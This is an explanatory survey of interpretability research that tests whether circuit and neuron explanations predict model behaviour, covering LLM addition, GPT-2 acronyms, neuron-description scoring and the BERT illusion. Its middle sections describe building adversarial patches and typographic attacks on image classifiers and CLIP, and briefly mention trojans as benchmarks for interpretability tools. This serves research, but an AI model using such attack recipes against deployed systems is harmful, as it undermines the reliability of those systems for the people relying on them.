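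Results for one model may not apply to another. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* used the same line-wrapping task on openly available models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts newlines. Because "@@" is meant to disrupt a model's character count, a test on a different model should begin by checking that the model can wrap text.

### Adding several numbers

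As with the small addition networks, carries allow more precise predictions because a tester can choose where they occur. People add from right to left, but a language model writes the answer from left to right, so it must compute whether the first digit includes a carry before it writes the later digits.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) studied three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. After seeing that accuracy fell sharply as the models added more three-digit numbers, the researchers looked for the cause using probes, simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a model's activations. While Gemma and Mistral were producing the first digit of a two-number sum, probes identified the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% by guessing. The probes did notably better on the middle digit. The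 researchers therefore proposed that the models look only one digit ahead.

They made this precise with a formula. Let t be the sum of the digits one place to the right, and m the largest carry that could arrive from further right. The model's guess for the carry is one of

t / 10, rounded down

(t + m) / 10, rounded down

and if the two differ, it picks one at random. With two numbers, m is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so both formulas give a carry of 1 and the model gets the first digit right. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9. The two formulas give 0 and 1, so the model should start its answer with 3 half the time, although the sum is 402.

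Baeumel and colleagues then wrote five sets of 100 sums to cover every way in which a carry can affect the first digit.

| Type of sum | Example | Forecast for the first digit |
|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens don't add up to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | Reliable |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | Reliable |
| Tens produce a carry themselves | 252 + 163 = 415 | Reliable |
| Tens add up to 9 and a carry arrives | 246 + 155 = 401 | Unreliable |
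| Tens add up to 9 and no carry arrives | 256 + 142 = 398 | Unreliable |

Gemma and Mistral did well on the first three types and had trouble with the last two. The last row is especially useful for distinguishing the one-digit rule from other explanations. The rule predicts that the models will fail on 256 + 142, which has no carries, and solve 252 + 163. If the models were simply bad at carrying, we would expect the reverse. If they always left out an uncertain carry, they would get 256 + 142 right every time.

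The rule also predicts overall accuracy, though the close match that Baeumel and colleagues report depends on how they calculated the prediction. Two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and the rule predicts errors only when the sum is 9. Baeumel and colleagues counted every sum equally and predicted that the models would get the first digit right (18 + 0.5) / 19 = 97.4% of the time. Gemma achieved 97.1% without an example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral achieved 94.6% and 97.5%.

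However, the 19 sums aren't equally common. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, while only one adds up to 18. When the sums are weighted by frequency, the predicted accuracy is about 95%, and Gemma's is higher. Even if all its errors without an example fell on the 10% or so of problems where the tens digits add up to 9, it would still get about 71% of those right. Gemma therefore probably has some information about the units digits, or guesses better than a coin toss. The rule identifies which problems are hard, but it overestimates how often Gemma gets them wrong.

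With more numbers, the carries can be larger and the rule becomes less reliable. For four numbers, m is 3, so the guess is uncertain whenever t ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens add up to 28, so the carry could be 2 or 3, and the model should start its answer with 8 or 9 at random. Counting all possible values of t equally gives a predicted accuracy of 87.8%, and weighting them by frequency gives about 85%. For eleven numbers, the equal-weight calculation gives 55%, close to the 50% expected from choosing between two digits at random.

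Baeumel and colleagues compared the forecasts with Gemma's and Mistral's answers on 5,000 problems for each number of operands from two to eleven. Both models' first-digit accuracy closely followed the predicted decline, though it was somewhat lower than predicted with eight or more operands. The researchers suspect this is because such long sums are rare in training data. They already knew that accuracy declined, so the decline itself is not a successful prediction. The shape of the curve is better evidence, because the formula has no parameters they could adjust to fit it.

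Llama-3 usually writes three digits as a single token, so probes could read all the digits of a three-digit answer at once. Baeumel and colleagues predicted that it would still look ahead by only one digit, rather than by a whole token. In a further test, they gave it problems with six-digit numbers, which it has to answer in two tokens, and measured its accuracy on the last digit of the first token.

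- In 111,234 + 111,514 there is no carry, so this digit should be easy.
- In 111,721 + 111,435 the hundreds produce a carry, which is one digit away, so it should also be easy.
- In 111,382 + 111,634 the carry starts at the tens and passes through the hundreds, which add up to 9, so it should be hard.

As predicted, accuracy on this digit dropped sharply only for sums of the third type. This is the riskiest of the predictions about addition, because it concerns a model that writes numbers differently and the alternative guess was reasonable.

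These experiments support a rule about what the models compute, but they don't identify the heads or MLP layers that compute it. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Someone might also have found the rule by sorting wrong answers by their carries alone. Baeumel and colleagues didn't test larger models, which may look further ahead. The forecasts concern answers that a model writes immediately, because a model that first works through the sum from right to left doesn't have to guess the carry.

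### Failures found first and explained afterwards

Researchers can also start with a model's errors and use the circuit to explain them. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo did this for acronyms in GPT-2 small in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model should continue with "O". They used activation patching to identify three attention heads that have most of the influence on the third letter. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its capital letter.

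This account implies that the model should succeed with every letter, so the researchers had no reason to expect particular failures and searched for some instead. They started from acronyms that the model completed correctly. They repeatedly adjusted the embedding of the third word to make the model more likely to fail, then replaced the word with the noun in their list whose embedding was closest to the adjusted one. They continued until they had 1,000 acronyms that the model got wrong.

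Third words beginning with A and S were unusually common among the failures. García-Carrasco and colleagues measured this for each letter as

(share among failures − share in the original data) / share in the original data

and reported that A was six times and S three times more likely to appear than in the original data. They then calculated how much each head contributed to the wrong answers. Head 10.10, one of the three in the circuit, contributed the most. On words beginning with A or S, it tended to promote the letter Q.

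The analysis narrows the problem down to one head, which would help someone repair the model, but it also counts against the original explanation. If head 10.10 copies the first letter of the third word, it shouldn't promote Q when that letter is A. The researchers learned about this exception from the failures, so the failures can't also count as successful predictions of the revised explanation.

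The search also can't show how often the model fails on words beginning with A. It kept only failures, and it may have favoured words whose embeddings were close to the starting word's. Even if it had sampled all failures evenly, a letter six times as common among failures as among all acronyms would only have six times the average failure rate. If the model failed on 1% of all acronyms, it would fail on only 6% of those whose third word begins with A.

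The revised account predicts that, on a new random sample of acronyms, the model will fail more often when the third word begins with A or S than with other letters, and that Q will be a common wrong answer. It also predicts that replacing the output of head 10.10 with its average will correct many of those errors but have little effect on errors on other letters. The sample would have to include acronyms that the model completes correctly, since a rule that describes only the failures can't predict which new inputs will fail.

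## Adversarial images built from interpreted visual features

By 2019, researchers were using explanations of image classifiers to design attacks on them. An image classifier takes a picture and computes a logit for each class on a fixed list. The most familiar list, from the ImageNet dataset, has 1,000 classes, such as "grey whale" and "frying pan". Pictures suit these tests well because researchers can paste an object into a photograph without changing the rest.

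Most of the attacks follow the same recipe.

1. **Interpret a unit.** Work out what a neuron or direction responds to, either from the photographs that activate it most or by synthesising an image that activates it strongly. The second method is called feature visualisation.
2. **Find the classes it supports.** A unit just before the output adds its activation times a weight to each class's logit, so the weights show which classes it favours.
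3. **Look for a mismatch.** Pick a unit that responds to something with no real connection to a class it supports.
4. **Paste and check.** Add that thing to an image of a different class and see whether the label changes to the predicted one.

Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.4 for "great white shark" and 0.1 for "grey whale", and pasting an object into a photo of a whale raises the unit's activation by 3. The shark's logit rises by 1.2 and the whale's by 0.3, so the label should change to shark if the whale's logit was ahead by less than 0.9. This calculation leaves out the object's other effects, such as covering part of the whale and activating other units.

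### Baseballs and sharks

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues studied InceptionV1, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest. They took one activation vector from each of a million training images and arranged the vectors on a map, with similar ones close together. They divided the map into cells, averaged the vectors in each cell, and synthesised an image to show what each average represents. They also estimated which classes each cell supports.

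When Carter and colleagues compared the cells for "grey whale" and "great white shark", they found that one cell on the shark side also strongly supported "baseball". The network apparently used the same detector for the red stitching on a ball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, so they pasted a baseball into a picture of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Without this comparison, the shark label would have been much harder to predict than the baseball label.

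Another cell supported both "scuba diver" and "steam locomotive", probably because air tanks are round and shiny. In a third pairing, adding noodles should have changed the classification from "frying pan" to "wok", but it did little to lower the score for "frying pan". The noodle cell favoured "wok" only slightly, so a reader could have predicted a weak effect from the atlas, although the article gives this reason after describing the result. The noodles are also a less interesting test because a person could guess that photographs of woks often contain noodles.

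Carter and colleagues then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the label to the target class on about 40% of the images. This rose to about half when they chose the best corner and size for each image, but choosing the best of several attempts would help even a patch with no special connection to the target.

As a control, they pasted in a patch of random noise, which tests whether merely covering part of the whale causes the error, but not whether any round object, or any object at all, would do the same. They also note, without giving numbers, that some comparisons between classes revealed no usable patch and that some cells had little or no effect.

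### Written words that mislead CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP, which it announced in 2021, on images and their captions from the internet. CLIP turns each image and each text into a vector, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that many neurons near the end of CLIP's image network respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and writing. For example, OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$".

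If a classifier uses that neuron to recognise piggy banks, then writing "$$$" on a photograph of a dog should make it more likely to output "piggy bank". Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. They first tried it with handwritten labels on household objects, then measured how often it worked on 1,000 ImageNet images, printing the text at the same eight positions on each. An attack succeeded if the target became the top class, and images that already had the target label were excluded.

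| Target class | Added text | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | From a neuron | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | By trying class names | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | From a neuron | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | From a neuron | 36.4% |

The text altered only 7 to 8% of the pixels. The success rates are high, but "trash" and "shark" are weak tests of the neuron explanation, because someone who believed only that CLIP labels a picture with whatever is written on it would have predicted both. That belief didn't require studying neurons, since one of CLIP's developers had already observed that it was learning to read, according to the article's contribution notes.

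"Meow" and "$$$" are riskier tests, since neither is the name of its target. They had the lowest success rates of the four, although both worked far more often than an arbitrary string presumably would. Goh and colleagues don't report a comparison with arbitrary strings. A useful comparison would print "moo" or "###" in the same eight places. If "moo" also made the model classify images as Siamese cats, that would cast serious doubt on the explanation.

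### Logical descriptions of neurons

A description such as "detects water" is too vague to imply much about new images. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced such labels with logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a classifier trained to recognise scenes. To score a formula, they used images in which people had marked every object, and compared the pixels that satisfy the formula with the pixels where the neuron is most active:

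overlap score = pixels in both sets / pixels in at least one set

If a formula covers 100 pixels, the neuron is active on 60, and 30 are in both sets, the score is 30/130, or 0.23. A search built longer formulas from the best short ones. The average score was 0.059 for a single concept and 0.099 for formulas with up to ten concepts. One neuron was first labelled "bullring", but the longer formula showed that it responds to sports grounds in general, except football fields. At a score of 0.099, the formula still misses most of the pixels where the neuron is active, or the neuron is inactive on most of the pixels the formula covers.

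Mu and Andreas then used the formulas to edit images by hand. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole", so they coloured the water in a swimming hole blue. The prediction changed to "grotto", both in the network they had examined and in several others trained on the same scenes. Another neuron supported "clean room" and also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", but not in all the other networks. The igloo result may reflect a peculiarity of the network they examined, whereas the blue water result probably reflects the training images.

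They also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. Objects that were too small didn't change the label. Once it was large enough, the igloo worked fairly reliably, while an edit meant to change "street" to "fire escape" was less reliable. The paper presents the edits as examples and gives no overall success rate, so a reader can't tell how many other edits failed.

The same paper contains a parallel test on language. The classifier receives a premise sentence and a hypothesis sentence, and labels the premise as implying the hypothesis, contradicting it, or doing neither. One neuron was active when the hypothesis contained "nobody". Its weights were 0.047 for "contradiction" and −0.117 for "implies", so each unit of activation raised the "contradiction" score by 0.164 relative to the "implies" score.

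The premise was "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", and the original hypothesis was "The ladies are cooking". Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The premise neither implies nor contradicts this, since someone else might be cooking too, but the classifier labelled the pair a contradiction, as predicted.

In another example, they predicted that the classifier's answer would stay the same. The original premise described a woman reaching down into a golf hole, which contradicts the hypothesis "A blond woman is sitting down". They removed the golf hole from the premise, leaving a woman who holds two golf balls and might well be sitting. The classifier still answered "contradiction", as expected if it relies on a neuron that responds to "sitting" in the hypothesis.

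Both predictions fit a simpler account, in which the classifier has learned which words usually accompany which answers. Mu and Andreas note that earlier researchers had found "nobody" to be one of the two words most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data, so someone could have predicted the first error from word counts alone. Examining the neuron also shows that this particular network learned the association, and where in the network to look for it. Mu and Andreas also warn against treating their descriptions as proof of what causes a neuron's activity.

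### Searching a library of patches

The patches so far depended on a person noticing something odd. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) instead used an optimiser and an image generator to synthesise patches that made a classifier mistake one class for another. They then looked for a recognisable theme in the patches and tested it with photographs of real objects. The patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured balls, so the researchers tried a traffic light. Pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee changed the output from "bee", at 55%, to "fly", at 97%.

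The real object is an important check because an optimised patch may work through faint patterns that people can't see, and a photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to contain the same ones. But the researchers tried about ten objects for most attacks, and displayed the six images out of 50 on which the object had the greatest effect. They called the evaluation a proof of concept.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search for the object.

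1. Synthesise ten patches that make images of the source class look like the target class to the network.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 natural image patches through the network and record the activations just before the output.
3. Keep the 300 natural patches whose activations are closest to those of the synthetic ones, leaving out any that the network itself considers likely to belong to the target class.
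4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 source images and keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

The method found working patches for all nine earlier ImageNet attacks of this type that the researchers knew of. They then applied it to every ImageNet class, pairing each with the five classes the network most often confused it with. Of the resulting 50,000 patches, 6.9% changed the label to the target on at least half the source images. These were the best of 1.5 million candidates, so objects chosen only for their similar activations would succeed less often.

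For comparison, the researchers cut patches from the middle of images of the target class and screened them just as strictly, and 10.4% succeeded. Pasting in a piece of a real printer was therefore only somewhat better at getting photocopiers classified as printers than pasting in something else, such as a cat. This comparison helps gauge the size of the effect, but it doesn't show how often an unrelated object would succeed.

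That question matters most for classes the network already confuses. If "printer" is a close second on a picture of a photocopier, almost anything that hides part of the photocopier could make "printer" the top prediction. Unrelated classes give a cleaner test, and the method mostly failed on them. Casper and colleagues tried to make the network mistake ten types of clothing for ten traffic-related classes, such as fire engines and traffic lights. Only one natural patch in 1,000 worked on at least half the images. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) also reports that attacks between dissimilar classes are possible but harder.

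The method was more convincing when researchers tested it on faults they already knew about. A trojan is a fault deliberately trained into a network, for example by teaching it to give one particular label to any image containing a certain patch. Casper and colleagues compared how well nine tools helped people identify trojans, and reported that this search and their earlier synthetic patches did best. Because the researchers know the fault, they can count a wrong interpretation as a failure even if it sounds plausible.

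### From a neuron's path through the network to an image

All of these explanations cover little more than what activates a unit and which class it supports. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) traces more of the path between a neuron and the output. The CLIP model it studies is a transformer that divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The model's MLP neurons have almost no direct effect on the output, and removing one also reveals little because other neurons compensate.

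The researchers therefore measured what each neuron contributes by way of the attention heads in later layers. Its second-order effect on an image is a sum over all patches and all later heads:

effect = sum of (activation × attention weight) × (a fixed vector computed from the weights)

Only the first bracket depends on the image. Each neuron's effect was significant on fewer than 2% of images and nearly always pointed along a single direction. CLIP's image and text vectors share one space, so Gandelsman and colleagues could express this direction as a weighted sum of the vectors for a few words. For many neurons, the sum included unrelated words, such as types of car together with "yacht".

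To find words that might mislead CLIP, they took the 100 neurons most relevant to telling two classes apart and scored each word as

score = sum over neurons of (the word's weight in the neuron × how strongly the neuron favours the wrong class)

Suppose "elephant" has a weight of 0.5 in a neuron that favours "dog" over "cat" by 0.3, and a weight of 0.2 in another that favours "dog" by 0.1. Its score is the sum of each weight times the neuron's effect, 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.17. A language model wrote scene descriptions that combined the correct class with high-scoring words, and an image generator turned them into pictures. In this example, a picture of a cat among elephants should make CLIP choose "dog".

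Gandelsman and colleagues produced 100 images for each of five pairs of classes and repeated this three times. They manually removed any image that lacked the right object or contained the wrong one. The table gives the average number of images, out of 100, that fooled CLIP.

| Object and wrong label | Words from second-order effects | Words from random neurons | Words similar to the class difference |
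|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog, deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird, frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship, truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship, automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

On average, only about 10 in 100 of the images fooled CLIP, but the comparisons make this stronger evidence than many of the higher rates elsewhere. CLIP had only two labels to choose from, so anything that hid the dog could have produced "deer", yet the unrelated clutter in the random-neuron images almost never did. The last column is an even better baseline because it uses CLIP's own text vectors but no knowledge of its neurons, and it averages about 2 in 100. The advantage is very clear for dogs and deer, but for birds and frogs it is small compared with the variation between runs.

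A fourth set of images, which used words from the neurons' indirect effects as measured by mean ablation, also averaged about 2 in 100. The result therefore depended on which path Gandelsman and colleagues traced, not just on their decision to look at neurons.

The low success rate has several possible causes. The language model sometimes left out the right class, and the image generator sometimes left out objects. The researchers also ignored how neurons affect each other and where later heads attend. In their example, a neuron that favours the wrong class may stay inactive because another neuron favours the right one. These omissions were hardly visible on ordinary images, where replacing every neuron's second-order effect in a layer with that neuron's single direction barely changed CLIP's accuracy.

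### Patterns computed from weights

Some networks allow a prediction of the size of the effect as well as its direction. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues studied layers that multiply pairs of weighted sums of the input instead of applying a nonlinear function to each sum. In a classifier with one such layer, the logit of a class is a sum of squares:

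logit = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + ...

Here x is the input image, and the patterns e and their strengths λ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of a matrix for that class, computed entirely from the weights. On handwritten digits, a few patterns accounted for most of the behaviour, and some looked like parts of the digit.

An attacker can add a pattern with a large positive λ to an image of a different digit. If λ₁ is 2 and the image's match with the first pattern (e₁ · x) is 0.5, that term of the logit is 0.5. Adding one unit of the pattern raises the match to 1.5 and the term to 4.5. The patterns for one class are at right angles to each other, so the other terms in that class's logit don't change. The logits of other classes do change, and the same formula gives those changes.

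Pearce and colleagues used such patterns to construct adversarial examples without searching for them. The complete formula is just the network rewritten, so its predictions can't be wrong. Predictions from only the top few patterns would test the claim that a handful is enough to predict the network's behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders are another source of features in ordinary vision models. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found that only 10 to 15% of neurons and features in CLIP could be used to steer its output. They also made CLIP more resistant to typographic attacks by suppressing selected features. If certain features carry the misleading word to the output, removing them should restore the right label, so this result is a successful prediction about an intervention. It doesn't show that someone could use the features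 to predict which new words will mislead CLIP.

### Predicting a unit's response by eye

Every attack that starts from a unit depends on a person correctly judging what activates it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested this judgement in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people synthetic images that strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. People chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were strongly activating photographs instead of synthetic images.

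The two photographs in each question came from opposite ends of the unit's range, so the choice was fairly easy. A later experiment, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), came closer to what an attacker needs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues covered one of two parts of a photograph with a square and asked people which square would change the unit's activation more. People who saw feature visualisations were right 68% of the time. People who saw nothing about the unit still beat chance, at 60%, presumably because covering the main object usually matters more than covering the background.

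By the skill score, the visualisations removed a fifth of the errors, (0.68 − 0.60) / 0.40. Ordinary photographs that activate the unit did about as well, at 66 to 67%. Newer networks are no easier to interpret in this way. *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks and found none whose units people could predict better than those of InceptionV1. With judgements this uncertain, many pasted objects unsurprisingly fail.

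### An association or a mechanism

If pasting a baseball onto an image of a whale makes the network classify it as a shark, that is good evidence that the network associates baseballs with sharks, but weaker evidence that the association depends on the detector for stitching and teeth. The baseball also adds a curved white shape and covers part of the whale, and either change could raise the shark logit through other units.

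An experimenter could separate these routes by pasting in the baseball and then resetting the detector to its activation on the original picture. In the invented example at the start, the detector shifts the scores towards the shark by 0.9. If the baseball shifts them by 1.0 in total, resetting the detector should remove nearly all of the effect and bring back "grey whale". If the baseball shifts them by 3.0, the detector accounts for less than a third of the effect, and the shark may stay in front. The baseball fools the network in both cases, but the explanation identifies the main reason only in the first.

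## Descriptions of language-model neurons and features tested on new text

Researchers have attached short descriptions, such as "days of the week", to hundreds of thousands of neurons and millions of autoencoder features in language models. Each description implies a prediction about which text will activate the neuron or feature. A neuron for days of the week, for example, should be active on "Thursday" and inactive on "pizza". Loss recovered doesn't depend on these descriptions, so it can't be used to test them. Researchers instead compare the predictions with activations on new text. Even a perfect description predicts only an activation, which is one step between the prompt and the model's output.

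### Scoring a description by its forecasts

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Suppose a researcher tests both descriptions on 100 passages, of which 12 contain "don't stop", 8 contain "won't stop", 20 use "stop" in some other way, and 60 don't contain the word.

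| Description | Passages forecast as active | Correct forecasts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 40 | 20 | 50% | 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 12 | 12 | 100% | 60% |

Precision is the share of forecast activations that occur. Recall is the share of actual activations that the description forecasts.

The first large project of this kind used a different measure, called simulation scoring. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied it to GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

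1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads passages on which a neuron is active and writes a short description.
2. **Simulate.** A model that sees only the description and some text predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

In "We won't stop at the stop sign", the feature from the example is active only on the first "stop". The broad description implies equal activation on both, so the correlation between implied and actual activations over the seven words is 0.65. In "We won't stop until Friday", the same description gets a perfect score. The score therefore depends on whether the test text includes uses of "stop" on which the feature is inactive.

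According to OpenAI's summary of the project, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring descriptions could do very badly on out-of-distribution text because they only describe a correlation.

Simulation is expensive because it requires a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced cheaper tests that require only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a model reads the description and a whole passage, and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the model reads the description and a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. For the "stop" feature, it should accept a mark on the first "stop" in the sentence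 about the sign and reject a mark on the second. With 100 passages per feature and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, scoring 100,000 features would cost about $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. A description that identifies the right word but ignores its context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Fuzzing scores agreed best with people's ratings of the descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, people rated how well a description fitted a passage, so these correlations don't show how well the description would predict activations on difficult text.

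Detection and fuzzing scores also depend on which inactive passages the tester includes. Suppose one passage in 1,000 contains "stop" in an unrelated setting. If the test has 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones, predictions based on the broad description will be right about 99.95% of the time. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive examples needs more work.

Results also depend on which active passages are chosen. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the strongest activations were concise but missed many weaker ones. Descriptions written from a wider range of passages covered more of these, but were sometimes too broad to be useful. A test that used only the strongest activations would have hidden this difference. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) argues that such procedural choices cause most of the variation in scores.

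### Sentences written to test the description

A more demanding test bases its examples on the description. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly chose 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else.

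To test the first half of the claim, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and write a sentence using each. For the second half, they searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron, then asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

On average, the neurons were inactive on 36% of the strings that matched their descriptions (a precision of 0.64), and half of the strings that activated them did not match (a recall of 0.50). For example, a neuron described as activating on days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one described as activating on four-digit years was active on "1959" but not on "2003".

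This reading is stricter than the original claim, which was only that a high-scoring description accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so some of the strings outside the descriptions may have activated the neurons only weakly. The zero threshold doesn't explain the first kind of error, in which a described word did not activate the neuron at all.

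The descriptions were still far better than descriptions taken from other neurons. Huang and colleagues compared them using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original descriptions averaged 0.56 and the mismatched ones averaged zero, but mismatched descriptions are an easy baseline to beat. A list of words that had activated the neuron in earlier text would be a fairer baseline, because it requires no understanding of what the words have in common.

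Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of only −0.1 with the F1 score. All the descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and within this narrow range a higher score did not indicate a better description. Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. Simulation used ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". This error can affect the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If 1% of passages contain it, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

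Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test whether the described neurons affect the output. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Other tasks involved converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capital cities.

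On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons related to numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen by their activations accounted for 80% of the effect. So the layer contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron had the expected effect.

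Some descriptions are too vague to test fairly. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to", which is too vague for a definite prediction. The researchers suggest that a language with exact meanings, such as a programming language, may be better suited to explanations.

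### A neuron whose meaning changes with the data

A description that fits one collection of text perfectly can be wrong about another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the vectors that BERT, an earlier language model from Google, computes for whole sentences, and looked for the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in BERT's last layer.

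The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly followed a different pattern in each of three text collections. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, they began with a date and described a historical event. In a collection of novels, they described people taking objects, such as a document or a walkie-talkie, from a bag or pocket. A description based on the Quora questions would not have predicted the neuron's top sentences in the other two collections.

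To measure how common this was, the researchers read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from a neuron, a random direction in activation space, or a random draw. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. The researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections of text.

The top sentences for random directions shared a pattern in 82% of sets, just as often as those for neurons did. An easily described set of top sentences is therefore not evidence that the model uses the neuron to represent the described property. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that these patterns arise because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours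 with something in common, and a different collection will have different neighbours there.

Neurons that promote one particular next token may be less prone to this problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied such neurons and argued that they should behave more consistently across contexts. The passages that most activated each neuron came from at least two collections of text, which makes a shared pattern more meaningful. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations were confined to one kind of text.

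### Guesses made without reading the text

Another way to avoid fitting a description to the examples is to derive it from the network's weights. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, did this with transcoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and imitates the layer's output, using only a few of its features at a time. For two transcoder features at the same position in the text,

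contribution of the earlier feature = its activation × a fixed connection strength

The connection strength depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. A similar calculation shows how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate a feature. For one feature in the first layer, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

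The researchers then tried to describe features in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small without reading any text that activated them. They could look at the activations and trace which earlier features contributed, but knew the passages only by number. They read the passages only after writing down a guess. They call these blind case studies, and the results were mixed.

| Feature | Guess | What the passages showed |
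|---|---|---|
| 355 | Semicolons in citations | Correct |
| 1447 | The word "All" | Correct |
| 235 | Past-tense synonyms of "catch" | Only "caught", with no synonyms |
| 479 | Phrases such as "with a total estimated" | Fitted many of the strongest activations but not the weaker ones |

The researchers had traced feature 355's activation to an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon. Many of the passages also had a comma before the year, but the researchers had not found a contribution from it. To test whether the comma mattered, they ran the model on "(Leisman, 1976;" and "(Leisman 1976;". The feature's activation was 12.5 with the comma and 12.1 without it, so they were right to leave the comma out of their explanation.

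The transcoders partly caused the error about "caught". In the passages that most activated the feature, "caught" was always a participle, as in "He was caught". The activation was 20.0 on that sentence and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0. This substitution removed most of the difference, so a researcher relying on it would probably have missed that the activation depended on grammar.

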